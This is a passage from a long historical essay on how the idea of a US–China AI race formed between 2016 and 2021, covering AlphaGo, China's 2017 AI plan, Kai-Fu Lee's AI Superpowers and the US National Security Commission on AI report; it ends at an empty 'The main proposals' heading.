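# US–China AI race narratives before 2024 and what later AGI scenarios took from them

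## How talk of a US–China AI race began, 2016–2018

An AI race is a contest in which each side expects large commercial gains, military gains or both from being ahead of the other in artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, many officials, executives and scholars have described the United States and China as being in such a race. People can believe this description, called the race narrative, and approve spending because of it, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers who worry about safety also use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on competitors to give up other values to gain or keep a lead.

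The idea of a US–China AI race developed between 2016 and 2023 in popular books, a US government commission's report, war novels and academic research agendas. Their writers could draw on the same events: a board-game match, a Chinese planning document, a remark by Vladimir Putin to schoolchildren, and a talk by Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company.

### AlphaGo and the Sputnik comparison

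In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Google said just after the match that the result had surprised its own team. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) explains that the program used two kinds of neural network, "policy networks" to pick moves and "value networks" to judge board positions. DeepMind trained both on games played by human experts and on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

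AlphaGo could play Go and nothing else. Researchers call such a system narrow AI, and apart from safety researchers, nearly everyone who wrote about a US–China race in these years meant narrow AI, such as face recognition, translation, self-driving cars and software for sorting drone video. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2016 both Google and the US government thought it was distant. The White House's National Science and Technology Council, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), judged it very unlikely that machines would reach broad human-level intelligence within 20 years. In a passage reprinted by Robotics Law Journal (2016), it described a "broad chasm" between the narrow systems of the day and general AI. The council's advice about foreign countries was mild. It recommended that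 the US government watch the field worldwide for early warning of important changes and talk to other governments about shared challenges.

The match drew a huge audience in China, though the figures are hard to reconcile. Google counted tens of millions of people watching live streams there, and 200 million page views for one hashtag on the social network Weibo. Kai-Fu Lee, in a passage from his book *AI Superpowers* that the Asia Society published, put the Chinese audience at more than 280 million and added that most Americans barely noticed the match. Kania found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, held high-level seminars on the match, and that its strategists took AlphaGo as proof that AI could one day help commanders make decisions in war. When AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, censors forbade websites to stream the games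 live.

Americans soon began calling AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment, meaning an event that shocks a country into a national technology effort, as the Soviet satellite did in the United States in 1957. Clark (2017) made the comparison in the newsletter *Import AI*, and Axios (2017) repeated it from the *New York Times*. Gregory Allen, a national security analyst, developed it most fully in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. He wrote that Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it, and that AlphaGo showed the Chinese the same about AI.

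AlphaGo's influence on Chinese policy is less clear than the phrase "Sputnik moment" suggests. Beijing had a three-year AI plan by May 2016, and the text in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that it was meant to carry out a 2015 State Council guideline, which predates Google's unveiling of AlphaGo in January 2016. People who use the comparison also disagree on the date. A review of Lee's book in the Star Tribune put the Sputnik moment at Ke Jie's defeat on 27 May 2017, but the State Council finished its big AI plan only six weeks later, on 8 July, which is very little time for a document of that size, and Kania was already describing a new "AI 2.0" mega-project on 5 June. The Seoul match is the better candidate, but even then AlphaGo probably lent urgency to a policy that was already under way.

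### China's plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to the opening lines in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), one purpose was to build China's "first-mover advantage" in AI, a benefit from being first that may be small or temporary. The plan also describes AI as a new focus of international competition and sets goals in three stages.

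| By | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

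(A trillion yuan was then about $160 billion.)

The State Council was frank about how far China had to go, listing a lack of major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, a shortage of top researchers, and weakness in high-end chips. Those chips provide compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. There was also disagreement about who led in research output. The State Council ranked China second in the world in papers and patents, while Kania, a few weeks earlier, had credited China with more papers and more citations than the United States.

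American readers mostly noticed the plan's main goals, and Axios headlined its report "China declares AI war with U.S." The plan's translators were less alarmed. In the opening part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a child's Christmas list, long on wishes and short on means, and thought it an error to see it merely as a bid for world domination. Most of the aims were domestic, such as managing the health costs of an ageing population, city transport and the conduct of civil servants. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) described how the plan is carried out. In English, the strategic goals take up 530 words, while the list of desired technologies, from maritime robots to smart fisheries, takes up 6,704. Local officials compete for promotion by picking items from that list and paying private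 companies to build them, through subsidies and public contracts. Nobody in Beijing directs the whole effort the way ministries directed the high-speed rail network.

An American general could still see the plan as a military concern. In her part of the translators' brief, Kania pointed to its provisions for sharing research between civilian and military bodies and for using AI to support command decisions. Defence was one goal among several. The "AI war" headline overstated its place in the plan, but a reader interested only in hospitals and buses could overlook it.

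### Putin's remark and Schmidt's dates

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a televised lesson in the Yaroslavl region, which organisers expected more than a million pupils to follow online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He said of AI: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) reported that he also thought it strongly undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised to share Russian know-how with the whole world if Russia came to lead. Even if the promise was insincere, he was warning against domination at least as much as aspiring to it. Although Putin was talking about Russia, his sentence about ruling the world fitted the US–China story very well, and writers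 on that subject adopted it.

Two months later, on 1 November, Eric Schmidt spoke at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Schmidt, who also chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, said China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025, and dominate the industries of AI by 2030. The press took this as his own forecast. Defense One's headline was typical: *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

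In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt attributed the three dates to the Chinese government, whose strategy he had just said he had read. His paraphrase went further than the original, since the State Council had promised only "some" world-leading technologies by 2025 and had not written of overtaking the United States by then. His own forecast, given when someone in the audience asked about the next five years, fell well short of Chinese superiority in 2025. He expected the American lead to continue while China caught up extremely quickly, so that the two might be roughly level around 2022, and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. He did think China's ambitions were credible, and told his audience they would be crazy to treat the Chinese as second-class.

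Others also misstated the dates. A month after the talk, Allen wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the State Council's target was 2030.

Schmidt wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research, and visas for foreign talent, including Iranian computer scientists. He invoked Sputnik to make his case, saying "This is that moment." Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) reported that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, drew the same parallel. The analogy had earlier described China's reaction to an American company's program. Americans took it over when China's response startled them, usually while asking for federal money. Clark and Allen both contrasted China's plans with cuts to US science spending.

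### Is AI like a weapon or like electricity?

Schmidt would not call the rivalry an arms race, even when a State Department official pressed him on it. He also doubted that the United States could keep AI from others, because the underlying mathematics was widely known and AI had no equivalent of fissile material. (Five years later Washington decided that advanced chips came close enough, and imposed export controls, legal limits on selling them abroad.)

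His doubts rested on a view of AI that the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out at length in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Horowitz argued that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile. It is a general-purpose technology, which changes many industries and brings benefits through diffusion, its spread into everyday use across an economy or an army. As a warning to the United States, he cited the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first thought of its planes as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies realized that a carrier was a floating airfield, and they got the benefit.

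Horowitz then described two possible futures. If civilian companies keep driving AI development, and armies can use much the same algorithms as shops and banks, military AI will spread quickly and whoever goes first will not stay ahead for long. If the important military uses need specialised defence research, rivals will find them harder to copy and early adopters will gain more. Compute could have the same effect, because if powerful systems need more of it than most countries and companies can afford, the richest will extend their lead. He did not claim to know which future was coming. He considered only narrow AI because, he argued, that was what would affect armies over the following two decades.

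### Three contests under one word

By 2018 writers were using "race" for at least three contests, which have different runners and different prizes.

One is market competition, in which companies backed by governments compete for customers, revenue and skilled people. The yuan targets in China's plan and most of what Schmidt said about Google concern this kind of competition. It has no finish line, and whoever is in second place can still do very well.

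In a military arms race, each side builds AI into its weapons, surveillance and command systems because the other is doing so. Each wants to be stronger than the other in a war that may never happen. The PLA's seminars on AlphaGo are evidence of this kind of contest, but much weaker evidence than deployed weapons would be.

The race to AGI is a contest to be first to build a system that matches people at all kinds of intellectual tasks. The competitors may be laboratories more than states, and some think the winner could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. Meyer connected Putin's remark to Bostrom and Elon Musk's fear that progress from early AI to superintelligence might be so fast that competing projects never catch up. Schmidt was dismissive of the idea in 2017. He put a question about battling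 superintelligences in "the movie department", and guessed that if anyone invented general intelligence, it would be DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory in London.

The three contests overlap. Allen observed that a joint civil-military site in China might test a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next. But a lead in one contest is poor evidence of a lead in another, and the contests were easy to confuse. Schmidt had said that China would dominate the *industries* of AI, but the Washington Examiner headlined its report of the talk "Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence". Critics later accused technology companies of exploiting such confusion in their lobbying.

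### The main texts, 2013–2023

By July 2018 there was enough writing on AI and international security for Zwetsloot (2018) to compile a long reading list. These are the works that matter most for what followed:

- 2013: Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, on machines that outthink people and on the decisive strategic advantage they might confer.
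- 2017: China's State Council, New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
- 2017: Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for a US intelligence research agency.
- 2017: Kania, *Battlefield Singularity*, on the Chinese military's thinking about AI.
- 2018: Michael Horowitz's article on AI and the balance of power.
- 2018: CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets AI beside the industrial revolutions.
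- 2018: Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, on the dangers of race talk.
- 2018: Allan Dafoe, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*.
- 2018: Kai-Fu Lee, *AI Superpowers*.
- 2021: the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
- 2021: Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, *2034*, a novel of war between the United States and China.
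- 2021: Daniel Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast in the form of a year-by-year story.
- 2023: Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a sceptical essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

The best-known AGI scenarios, which describe step by step how AGI arrives and what states and companies do about it, were published later. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, appeared in April 2025. Both describe a race to AGI between the United States and China.

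## Kai-Fu Lee's case that China would overtake the United States

In September 2018, fourteen months after the State Council issued its AI plan, Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*. He predicted that China would soon match or even overtake the United States in developing and using AI. He meant commercial competition, and wrote about loans, food delivery and self-driving cars. He said little about armies and thought AGI was too remote to plan for.

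Lee, a native of Taiwan, studied at Columbia and at Carnegie Mellon, where he built an early speech recogniser that worked for any speaker. He then worked at Apple, founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and ran Google's Chinese business until September 2009, a few months before Google gave up its search engine there. He next started a venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures. In a talk soon after the book came out, available in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said the firm invested only in China, with AI as its biggest field.

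So he had a financial interest in being believed. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren't Ready for Chinese AI*, he told Americans not to underestimate companies he was funding. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that his companies had sold a lot more software after the State Council's plan appeared, because banks that read it became more willing to buy. But his job had also shown him how Chinese start-ups worked from the inside, which few people writing about them in English had seen.

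### From discovery to implementation, from expertise to data

Lee's argument starts from deep learning, a method in which many-layered networks of simple units find patterns in very large amounts of data. He regarded it as the only real breakthrough in AI in sixty years. Since researchers had already published it, he thought most of the hard abstract work was over. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, compared the moment to the years when people had electricity and were working out how to light rooms, cook food and power trains with it. He called this a shift from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. The country with the most brilliant scientists wins in an age of discovery, but having many competent engineers and pushy founders may matter more in an age of implementation.

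Lee also described a second shift, from an age of expertise to an age of data. A deep-learning system improves as it trains on more examples. Lee argued that once a company has enough computing power and good enough engineers, the amount of data it holds determines how well its product works. A better product attracts more users, who supply more data. Lee thought this cycle favored China, which he called the Saudi Arabia of data.

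Lee's prediction that China would come out ahead depends on both steps. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first, his premise that there would be no second deep learning, "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead another such leap. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding also challenged this premise in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review for *Foreign Affairs*. They pointed out that researchers had laid the foundations of deep learning decades earlier and had kept improving it since through small and medium-sized innovations. Laboratories that do basic research would therefore keep gaining an edge, and Lee himself granted that America was far stronger in that area.

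Lee's history of the field gives the reviewers some support. In *We Are Here To Create*, a talk from March 2018, he recalled that an earlier wave of neural networks stalled for lack of data and computing power, although researchers had already invented most of the technology. He credited the revival partly to Google's banks of parallel servers, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's later specialised chips. Yet in the book he treats compute only as a threshold that both countries will cross, and he omits it from his list of what decides the outcome.

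### The four inputs

Kai-Fu Lee compared China and the United States on four factors. He thought China had more data and hungrier entrepreneurs, enough AI scientists, and a government friendlier to AI.

Lee's favourite evidence for China's advantage in data was the mobile phone. In one of the book's stories, two thieves went to Hangzhou to rob shops and, when they were arrested, asked where all the cash was. Customers there paid by phone, and Lee liked to add that beggars held up codes for passers-by to scan. Micheál Kelly, a Canadian business-school dean who reviewed the book for the Ottawa Business Journal, put China's internet users at more than 800 million and its smartphone users at 753 million, 65 per cent of whom had enabled mobile payments. Each payment records who bought what, where and when. Lee estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American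 equivalent and collected three to four times as much data about each, which makes roughly a tenfold advantage.

The estimate compares home markets, but big American companies also have users abroad. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, the interviewer asked whether Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, really had more data than Google. Lee conceded that Google probably had more users, but he pointed to two other measures. He said Google's users are spread across countries, so what it learns in Estonia may not help it in India, whereas Tencent's users share a language and habits. He also said Tencent knows more about each user, since the average Chinese internet user spent half of their online time in WeChat. These points are fair for products aimed at Chinese consumers but weaker for a product that has to work in many countries.

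Lee argued that the copying for which Americans dismissed Chinese internet companies had made their founders stronger competitors. He agreed that the companies had begun as copycats, but because everyone copied, none could survive on one good idea. Those that survived what he called the coliseum had learned to compete on speed, price and detail. The shopping site Taobao beat eBay in China by letting sellers list goods free and by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrived. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that managers of foreign companies were usually salespeople who set themselves low targets, beat them and went home to a promotion after two years, while their Chinese rivals might own 60 per cent of their companies and wanted everyone else to lose.

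Zwetsloot and colleagues called Lee's treatment of the Chinese technology sector excellent and highlighted his example of Dianping, which began as a restaurant review site like the American company Yelp. Yelp tried offering delivery through the restaurants' own arrangements and then retreated to reviews, while Dianping built a payment system and a fleet of scooter riders. The difference was partly cultural and partly legal. Because intellectual property protection is weak in China, a company there needs something that a rival cannot copy in a week, such as a delivery fleet. The fleet also brings in data from the physical world.

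Lee's claim about China's scientists was more modest than his critics sometimes suggested. He estimated that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among perhaps the top thousand AI scientists worldwide, but that China had somewhat more of the next hundred thousand and many more of the next million. China was therefore "fully equipped with engineers to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI". He doubted that China could close the gap at the top, because the world's best students want to study in the United States, while Chinese universities attract mainly Chinese students.

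Lee thought the central government's plans set a tone to which local officials and private companies respond, and he did not see Beijing as a vast funder of research. His example was an earlier campaign for mass entrepreneurship. When he founded Sinovation, he had to wine and dine the parents and fiancées of people he wanted to hire to persuade them that a start-up was a respectable place to work. After five years of official encouragement, he no longer had to. Local governments also built things that companies could not, such as a highway in Zhejiang with sensors that communicate with cars, which Lee compared to President Eisenhower's interstate highways. He admitted that such policy wastes money but thought it got results.

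The reviewers in *Foreign Affairs* found that too kind. They noted that China had announced a $150 billion fund for semiconductors, but by late 2018 the fund had invested only $12 billion in four years, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Lee's account of officials setting a tone mostly holds up against this objection, because it didn't depend on the money. But his account fits software that a bank can buy within a month much better than it fits chips.

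### Four waves, with a score for each

Lee divided AI into four overlapping waves. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases to choose the advertisements, videos and news a person sees. Business AI searches the records that banks, insurers and hospitals already hold. It can find signals no loan officer would look for, such as the battery level of an applicant's phone, which correlates slightly with repayment. Perception AI adds cameras and microphones, as in face recognition at airports and voice-controlled speakers. Autonomous AI adds movement, as in self-driving cars, fruit-picking robots, and a $300,000 dishwashing machine from a company Lee had invested in.

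For each wave, Lee estimated the balance of strength between the two countries at the time of writing and five years later. The American share comes first.

| Wave | US–China, 2018 | US–China, forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | 90–10 | 50–50 |

These figures are a well-placed investor's guesses, and they are milder than the book's reputation suggests. Lee's numbers for 2023 put China ahead in two waves, level in a third and still far behind in business AI, where American companies had kept better-organized records for longer. If the waves are weighted equally, China moves from well behind overall to slightly ahead, and autonomous AI alone accounts for nearly half of that change. The forecast that China would pass the United States therefore depended heavily on self-driving vehicles,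 where Lee expected Chinese roads and permissive officials to make up for a large American head start.

Lee's confidence about perception was better supported. In BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, an interview from spring 2018, he said that four Chinese computer-vision companies led the world in applying the technology. He also said that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and drones were all Chinese. A high valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, though, and Lee added that China was "still substantially behind" on the technology itself.

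### The forecast of $15.7 trillion

To show how much was at stake, Lee cited an estimate by the accounting and consulting firm PwC that AI would add about $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The exact figure in PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017) is $15.7 trillion, in 2016 prices. PwC projected gains of $7.0 trillion for China (26.1 per cent of its GDP) and $3.7 trillion for North America (14.5 per cent). Together these come to $10.7 trillion, which PwC rounded up to 70 per cent of the world total. Zwetsloot and colleagues, among others, repeated this as the share of China and the United States, though PwC's figure was for China and North America.

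The estimate fits Lee's claim that two economies would get most of the benefit from AI, but it is poor evidence about who would lead in the technology. PwC forecast how much each economy would gain from using AI, and expected 58 per cent of the gains in 2030 to come from consumption, as customers responded to better and more personalised products. A country can get much of that gain using software invented elsewhere.

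*How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) highlighted Lee's warning that countries other than the United States and China would "be left to pick up the scraps". PwC forecast smaller gains for developing countries because they would adopt AI more slowly, but Lee's reasons were more structural. The feedback between users and data favors companies that are already large, so the countries that have giant companies keep them. Poor countries have also usually begun to grow by making cheap goods for export, which they can no longer do if robots can do the work for less than their workers can.

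### Lee's doubts about AGI

Lee rejected the well-known warnings in 2018 that machines would outthink humanity, calling the dystopian talk "just nonsense" in *We Are Here To Create*. He argued that people were mistaking exponential growth in the applications of one mature invention for exponential progress in AI, and that this growth would end when companies had tried them all. In his view, general AI would take dozens of big breakthroughs, and the field had made one since the 1950s. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was pretty confident we would not see human-level intelligence within twenty years. He did not rule it out forever, because a responsible scientist a thousand years ago would have seen no way for people to fly.

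Lee still held this view in 2020, when he told Project Syndicate that there were no known algorithms for AGI and no clear engineering route to it. By August 2026, when he was running his own AI company, 01.AI, he expected AI to have an advantage over people in every field that involves data, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). He still saw intuition and human trust as belonging to people.

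Lee saw AI as a set of applications, like the uses of electricity. On that view, one country could make money by leading in face recognition while its rival made money from something else, and neither would win the race for good. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires AGI, which Lee did not expect anyone to build for decades, if ever. A reader who accepted Lee's claims about China's data but not his view of AGI would expect a far more frightening race than the one he described.

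### Jobs, and the half of the book that readers skipped

IEEE Spectrum called Lee's *AI superpowers* (2018) "something of a bait and switch", and the chapter titles support this description. Five chapters deal with China, Silicon Valley and the four waves of AI, while the other four have titles such as "Utopia, dystopia, and the real AI crisis" and "The wisdom of cancer". Lee says outright that who wins matters less than what automation will do to people in both countries.

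Lee predicted that machines would be technically able to do 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs within about two decades, and that unemployment might rise by 20 to 25 percentage points as a result. He gave two answers to the common reply from economists that earlier machines created more jobs than they destroyed. First, steam and electricity took a century or more to spread, but people would have about one generation to adjust to AI because software can be copied instantly. Second, the power loom broke skilled weaving into simple tasks that unskilled people could do, whereas recent information technology has mostly made skilled people more productive and left unskilled people with less to offer.

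He thought a payment from the state would not solve this, since most people also get a sense of worth from work. He had been an extreme case himself, working a hundred hours a week until he fell ill with lymphoma and regretted spending so little time with his family. So he wanted displaced workers to move into jobs that depend on human warmth. His example was a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis and a larger number of carers, with less training, listen to the patient and explain the diagnosis. On the radio station WBUR (2018), he wondered whether everyone might work part-time in 30, 50 or 80 years.

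The chapters on jobs also bear on the race, a connection reviewers mostly missed. IEEE Spectrum asked Lee whether societies might simply decline to automate. He replied that individual governments could slow down but humanity could not, and gave the example of an American truckers' union that was asking President Trump to forbid tests of driverless trucks on highways. If the union succeeded, he said, Chinese companies would run the tests, gather the data, improve the trucks and export them, and America would have to automate anyway, as a customer. This is a race dynamic in the strict sense, with jobs as the value that competitors give up. Lee presented it as a fact, though he said in the same interview that the contest between the two countries was not the big question.

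### Did Lee describe a zero-sum race?

In the last chapter of *AI Superpowers*, Lee warned that talk of an AI race could encourage zero-sum thinking, in which one side can gain only if the other loses. He asked readers to think of exports of steam engines and lightbulbs instead of an arms race. He told BCG that AI was "a very collaborative area", because researchers publish immediately and share their code, and that it was far less military than nuclear technology. His main argument for calm was that Chinese and American internet companies live in parallel universes. If a Chinese investor backs a Chinese company that sells to Chinese customers, he argued, no American loses when it succeeds.

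This holds only while each side stays in its own universe, which Lee did not expect. In the same BCG interview, he called it naive to think Chinese companies would be content with China. He expected the United States to win the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, thought China had good chances in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Islamic countries, and left South America open. Since he also expected AI markets to be close to winner-take-all, the two sides' companies would compete for the same customers in much of the world, which is far short of war but is not mutual gain.

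Readers drew different messages from *AI Superpowers*. In an endorsement on the book's website, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, praises Lee's "careful dissection of why US vs China is not a zero-sum game". The technology writer Robert Scoble found in it the message that "the Chinese are coming and are positioned to dominate the AI era". The headline of *The Economist*'s review said that China would prevail, but the magazine's year-end notice, which AI Superpowers' *About the Book* reprints, called the book thought-provoking "if not altogether convincing". In the excerpt that the Asia Society published, Lee writes that AI is China's best chance to catch up with "and possibly surpass" the United States. Shymanska (2019), in *Book Review of "AI Superpowers"*, quotes the sentence with "probably" in place of "possibly", which makes the claim stronger.

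Zwetsloot and colleagues put much of the blame on Lee. They wrote that his warnings came "too little, too late" in a book with that title and tone, and that he had filled gaps in the evidence in ways that made China look good. They also noted that Lee never explained why an advantage in predicting what Chinese shoppers want should alter the balance of power between states, although the phrase "New World Order" on the cover suggests that it will. The criticism seems right, since Lee scored the two countries against each other in a table, which invites readers to ask who is winning.

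### What he left out about China's government

Several reviewers complained of a different omission. One, quoted on the review site Book Marks, admired the account of start-up culture but "was surprised that Lee seems untroubled by China's political system". This reviewer wrote that Lee praised the state's ability to mobilise investment but did not mention how brittle a society without freedom of expression and dissent may be. Another objected that much of what Lee fondly calls copying is theft.

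At the Council on Foreign Relations, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy asked Lee whether he worried about AI as a tool of repression, and whether he ever discussed with officials what would go too far. He answered that no government consulted him on anything and that he was happy to be left alone to invest. Earlier he had said that a strong state might handle a jobs crisis better, but added that he was not advocating any form of government.

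The first reviewer was certain that Lee held back on politics because the government controls so much of the economy in which he works. That is a guess, and Lee may have preferred to write about business. Either way, the omission weakens his argument, because two of his four inputs depend on politics. Chinese companies were strong in face recognition partly because the authorities put so much effort into street surveillance, and his gladiatorial founders could keep competing only as long as the Communist Party let them.

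## The US commission's case that America must organize to win

In August 2018, a month before Kai-Fu Lee's book came out, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to study what AI meant for American defence. Section 1051 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 established it on 13 August, according to Chinascope's *Expert Group Issued Artificial Intelligence Report*. NSCAI's *Preface* describes a remit that ran from competitiveness and research funding to military risk and ethics. The commissioners had to advise the president and Congress on what to do about AI, whereas Lee had asked whose companies would make money from it.

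Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, whose 2017 talk had put China's dates into the headlines, was chair, and Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Four other members held senior posts at companies that sell cloud computing: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to take over the company, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. Another member, Jason Matheny, had headed the intelligence agencies' research arm and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

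The commissioners issued several interim reports, released a full draft in January 2021, and voted on the final report before submitting it on 1 March. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) described the vote as unanimous. The final report is 756 pages long, partly because it includes draft laws and executive orders, as well as "blueprints" that accompany its 16 chapters and spell out the steps for each department.

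### Why the commissioners wanted the government to lead

The commission's argument starts from the claim that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) predicted that AI would cut the time for some military decisions from minutes to seconds, and that people could not fend off drone swarms, cyber attacks or missiles at that pace without AI. So even a country that never wanted AI weapons would need AI to defend itself. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on which country is ahead.

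NSCAI's *Final Report* said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China already a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The public evidence for these claims was thin. In the introduction to the January draft, the footnote for the claim that China was a peer cites a 2020 article by Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison. The footnote for the claim that China could overtake the United States cites an index compiled by a news outlet, Tortoise Media.

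The commissioners also took up Lee's cycle of users and data, which he had applied to business. They feared that if Chinese companies came to run other countries' networks, social media and online shops, Beijing could harvest the users' data, spread propaganda and coerce governments. They noted that Chinese law makes it nearly impossible for a company to keep its data from the authorities. Their argument gives a reason why an advantage with consumers would alter the balance of power between states, which Zwetsloot and colleagues had found missing in Lee. But it depends on Chinese platforms winning abroad, which their success at home did not guarantee.

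In the conclusion of the executive summary, the commissioners also wrote, "We know advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." Their January draft had made a narrower claim, that whoever first turned AI developments into applications would have the advantage. By March, they had broadened the claim from using AI to AI itself. In neither version did they specify how large the advantage would be or how long it would last.

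The claim also seems to conflict with another passage in the draft, where the commissioners observed that AI tools were spreading fast and that non-experts could use many of them. If everyone can download the tools, being first should not help for long. To reconcile the two, Schmidt and Work wrote that open-source tools were spreading, but that the compute and data needed at the cutting edge were growing so fast that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. Michael Horowitz had treated this as only one of two possible futures, and the commissioners chose to plan for it.

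Finally, the commissioners argued that private effort would not be enough. They wanted companies and universities to keep doing most AI development, but doubted that even large technology firms could match the Chinese state's resources, and called for a mix of public and private work. MacroPolo's account contradicts their description of China as following a centrally directed plan. They probably also underestimated private funding, since American companies went on to pay for the largest AI systems themselves.

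Schmidt and Work defended acting on such uncertain knowledge with a dilemma they took from Henry Kissinger. A statesman has the most freedom to act when he knows little, and has often lost it by the time he knows enough. Chip factories and trained engineers take years to produce, so a government that waits for proof that it is falling behind will respond too late. This is the best reason to accept the commission's case despite its gaps. But the same reasoning would support almost any expensive precaution against almost any rival, so it cannot settle how much to spend.

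### Not like the moon race

Near the top of the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that "the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon." They also rejected comparisons with a stealth bomber and with electricity. In January they had still called AI a general-purpose technology, though a very different kind from electricity.

The commissioners' draft had explained how competition with China over AI differs from the space race. Soviet and American engineers worked in separate programmes, and the two countries hardly traded. American and Chinese researchers share projects, students move between the countries, mostly from China to the United States, and companies depend on the same supply chains and markets. Lee's picture of parallel universes can also be true, because he was thinking of consumer apps, while the commissioners were thinking of laboratories and suppliers.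 Their picture is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to win, because it means the United States cannot easily hurt Chinese AI without hurting its own.

The report still used the language of winning. Part II is headed "Winning the Technology Competition", and Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win" the AI competition with China. The commissioners did not define winning in the executive summary. Unlike a moon race, which ends when somebody lands, a contest over the use of AI in hospitals, offices and armies has no clear endpoint, so a reader could take "win" to mean anything from keeping a modest lead to dominating China.

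The commissioners were also more sober about AI in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They wrote in the draft that putting AI to use is "a slog even after the science is settled." Organisations have to gather and clean data, adapt software to old equipment, and persuade staff to change how they work. They expected many of the most important effects to come from existing algorithms, some more than ten years old. By this reasoning, a country with the world's best laboratories could still fall behind if its army and civil service never learned to use what the laboratories made.

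That worry was mainly about the US government. The commissioners thought its biggest obstacle was a shortage of people who understood the technology. They wanted it to move fast but carefully, and borrowed a basketball coach's advice to be quick without hurrying. They urged caution because they expected soldiers to refuse to use systems that failed, and the public to refuse to support them. Researchers who worry about race dynamics fear that competitors will skip tests to finish first, but the commissioners expected skipping tests to slow the government down.

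### The main proposals

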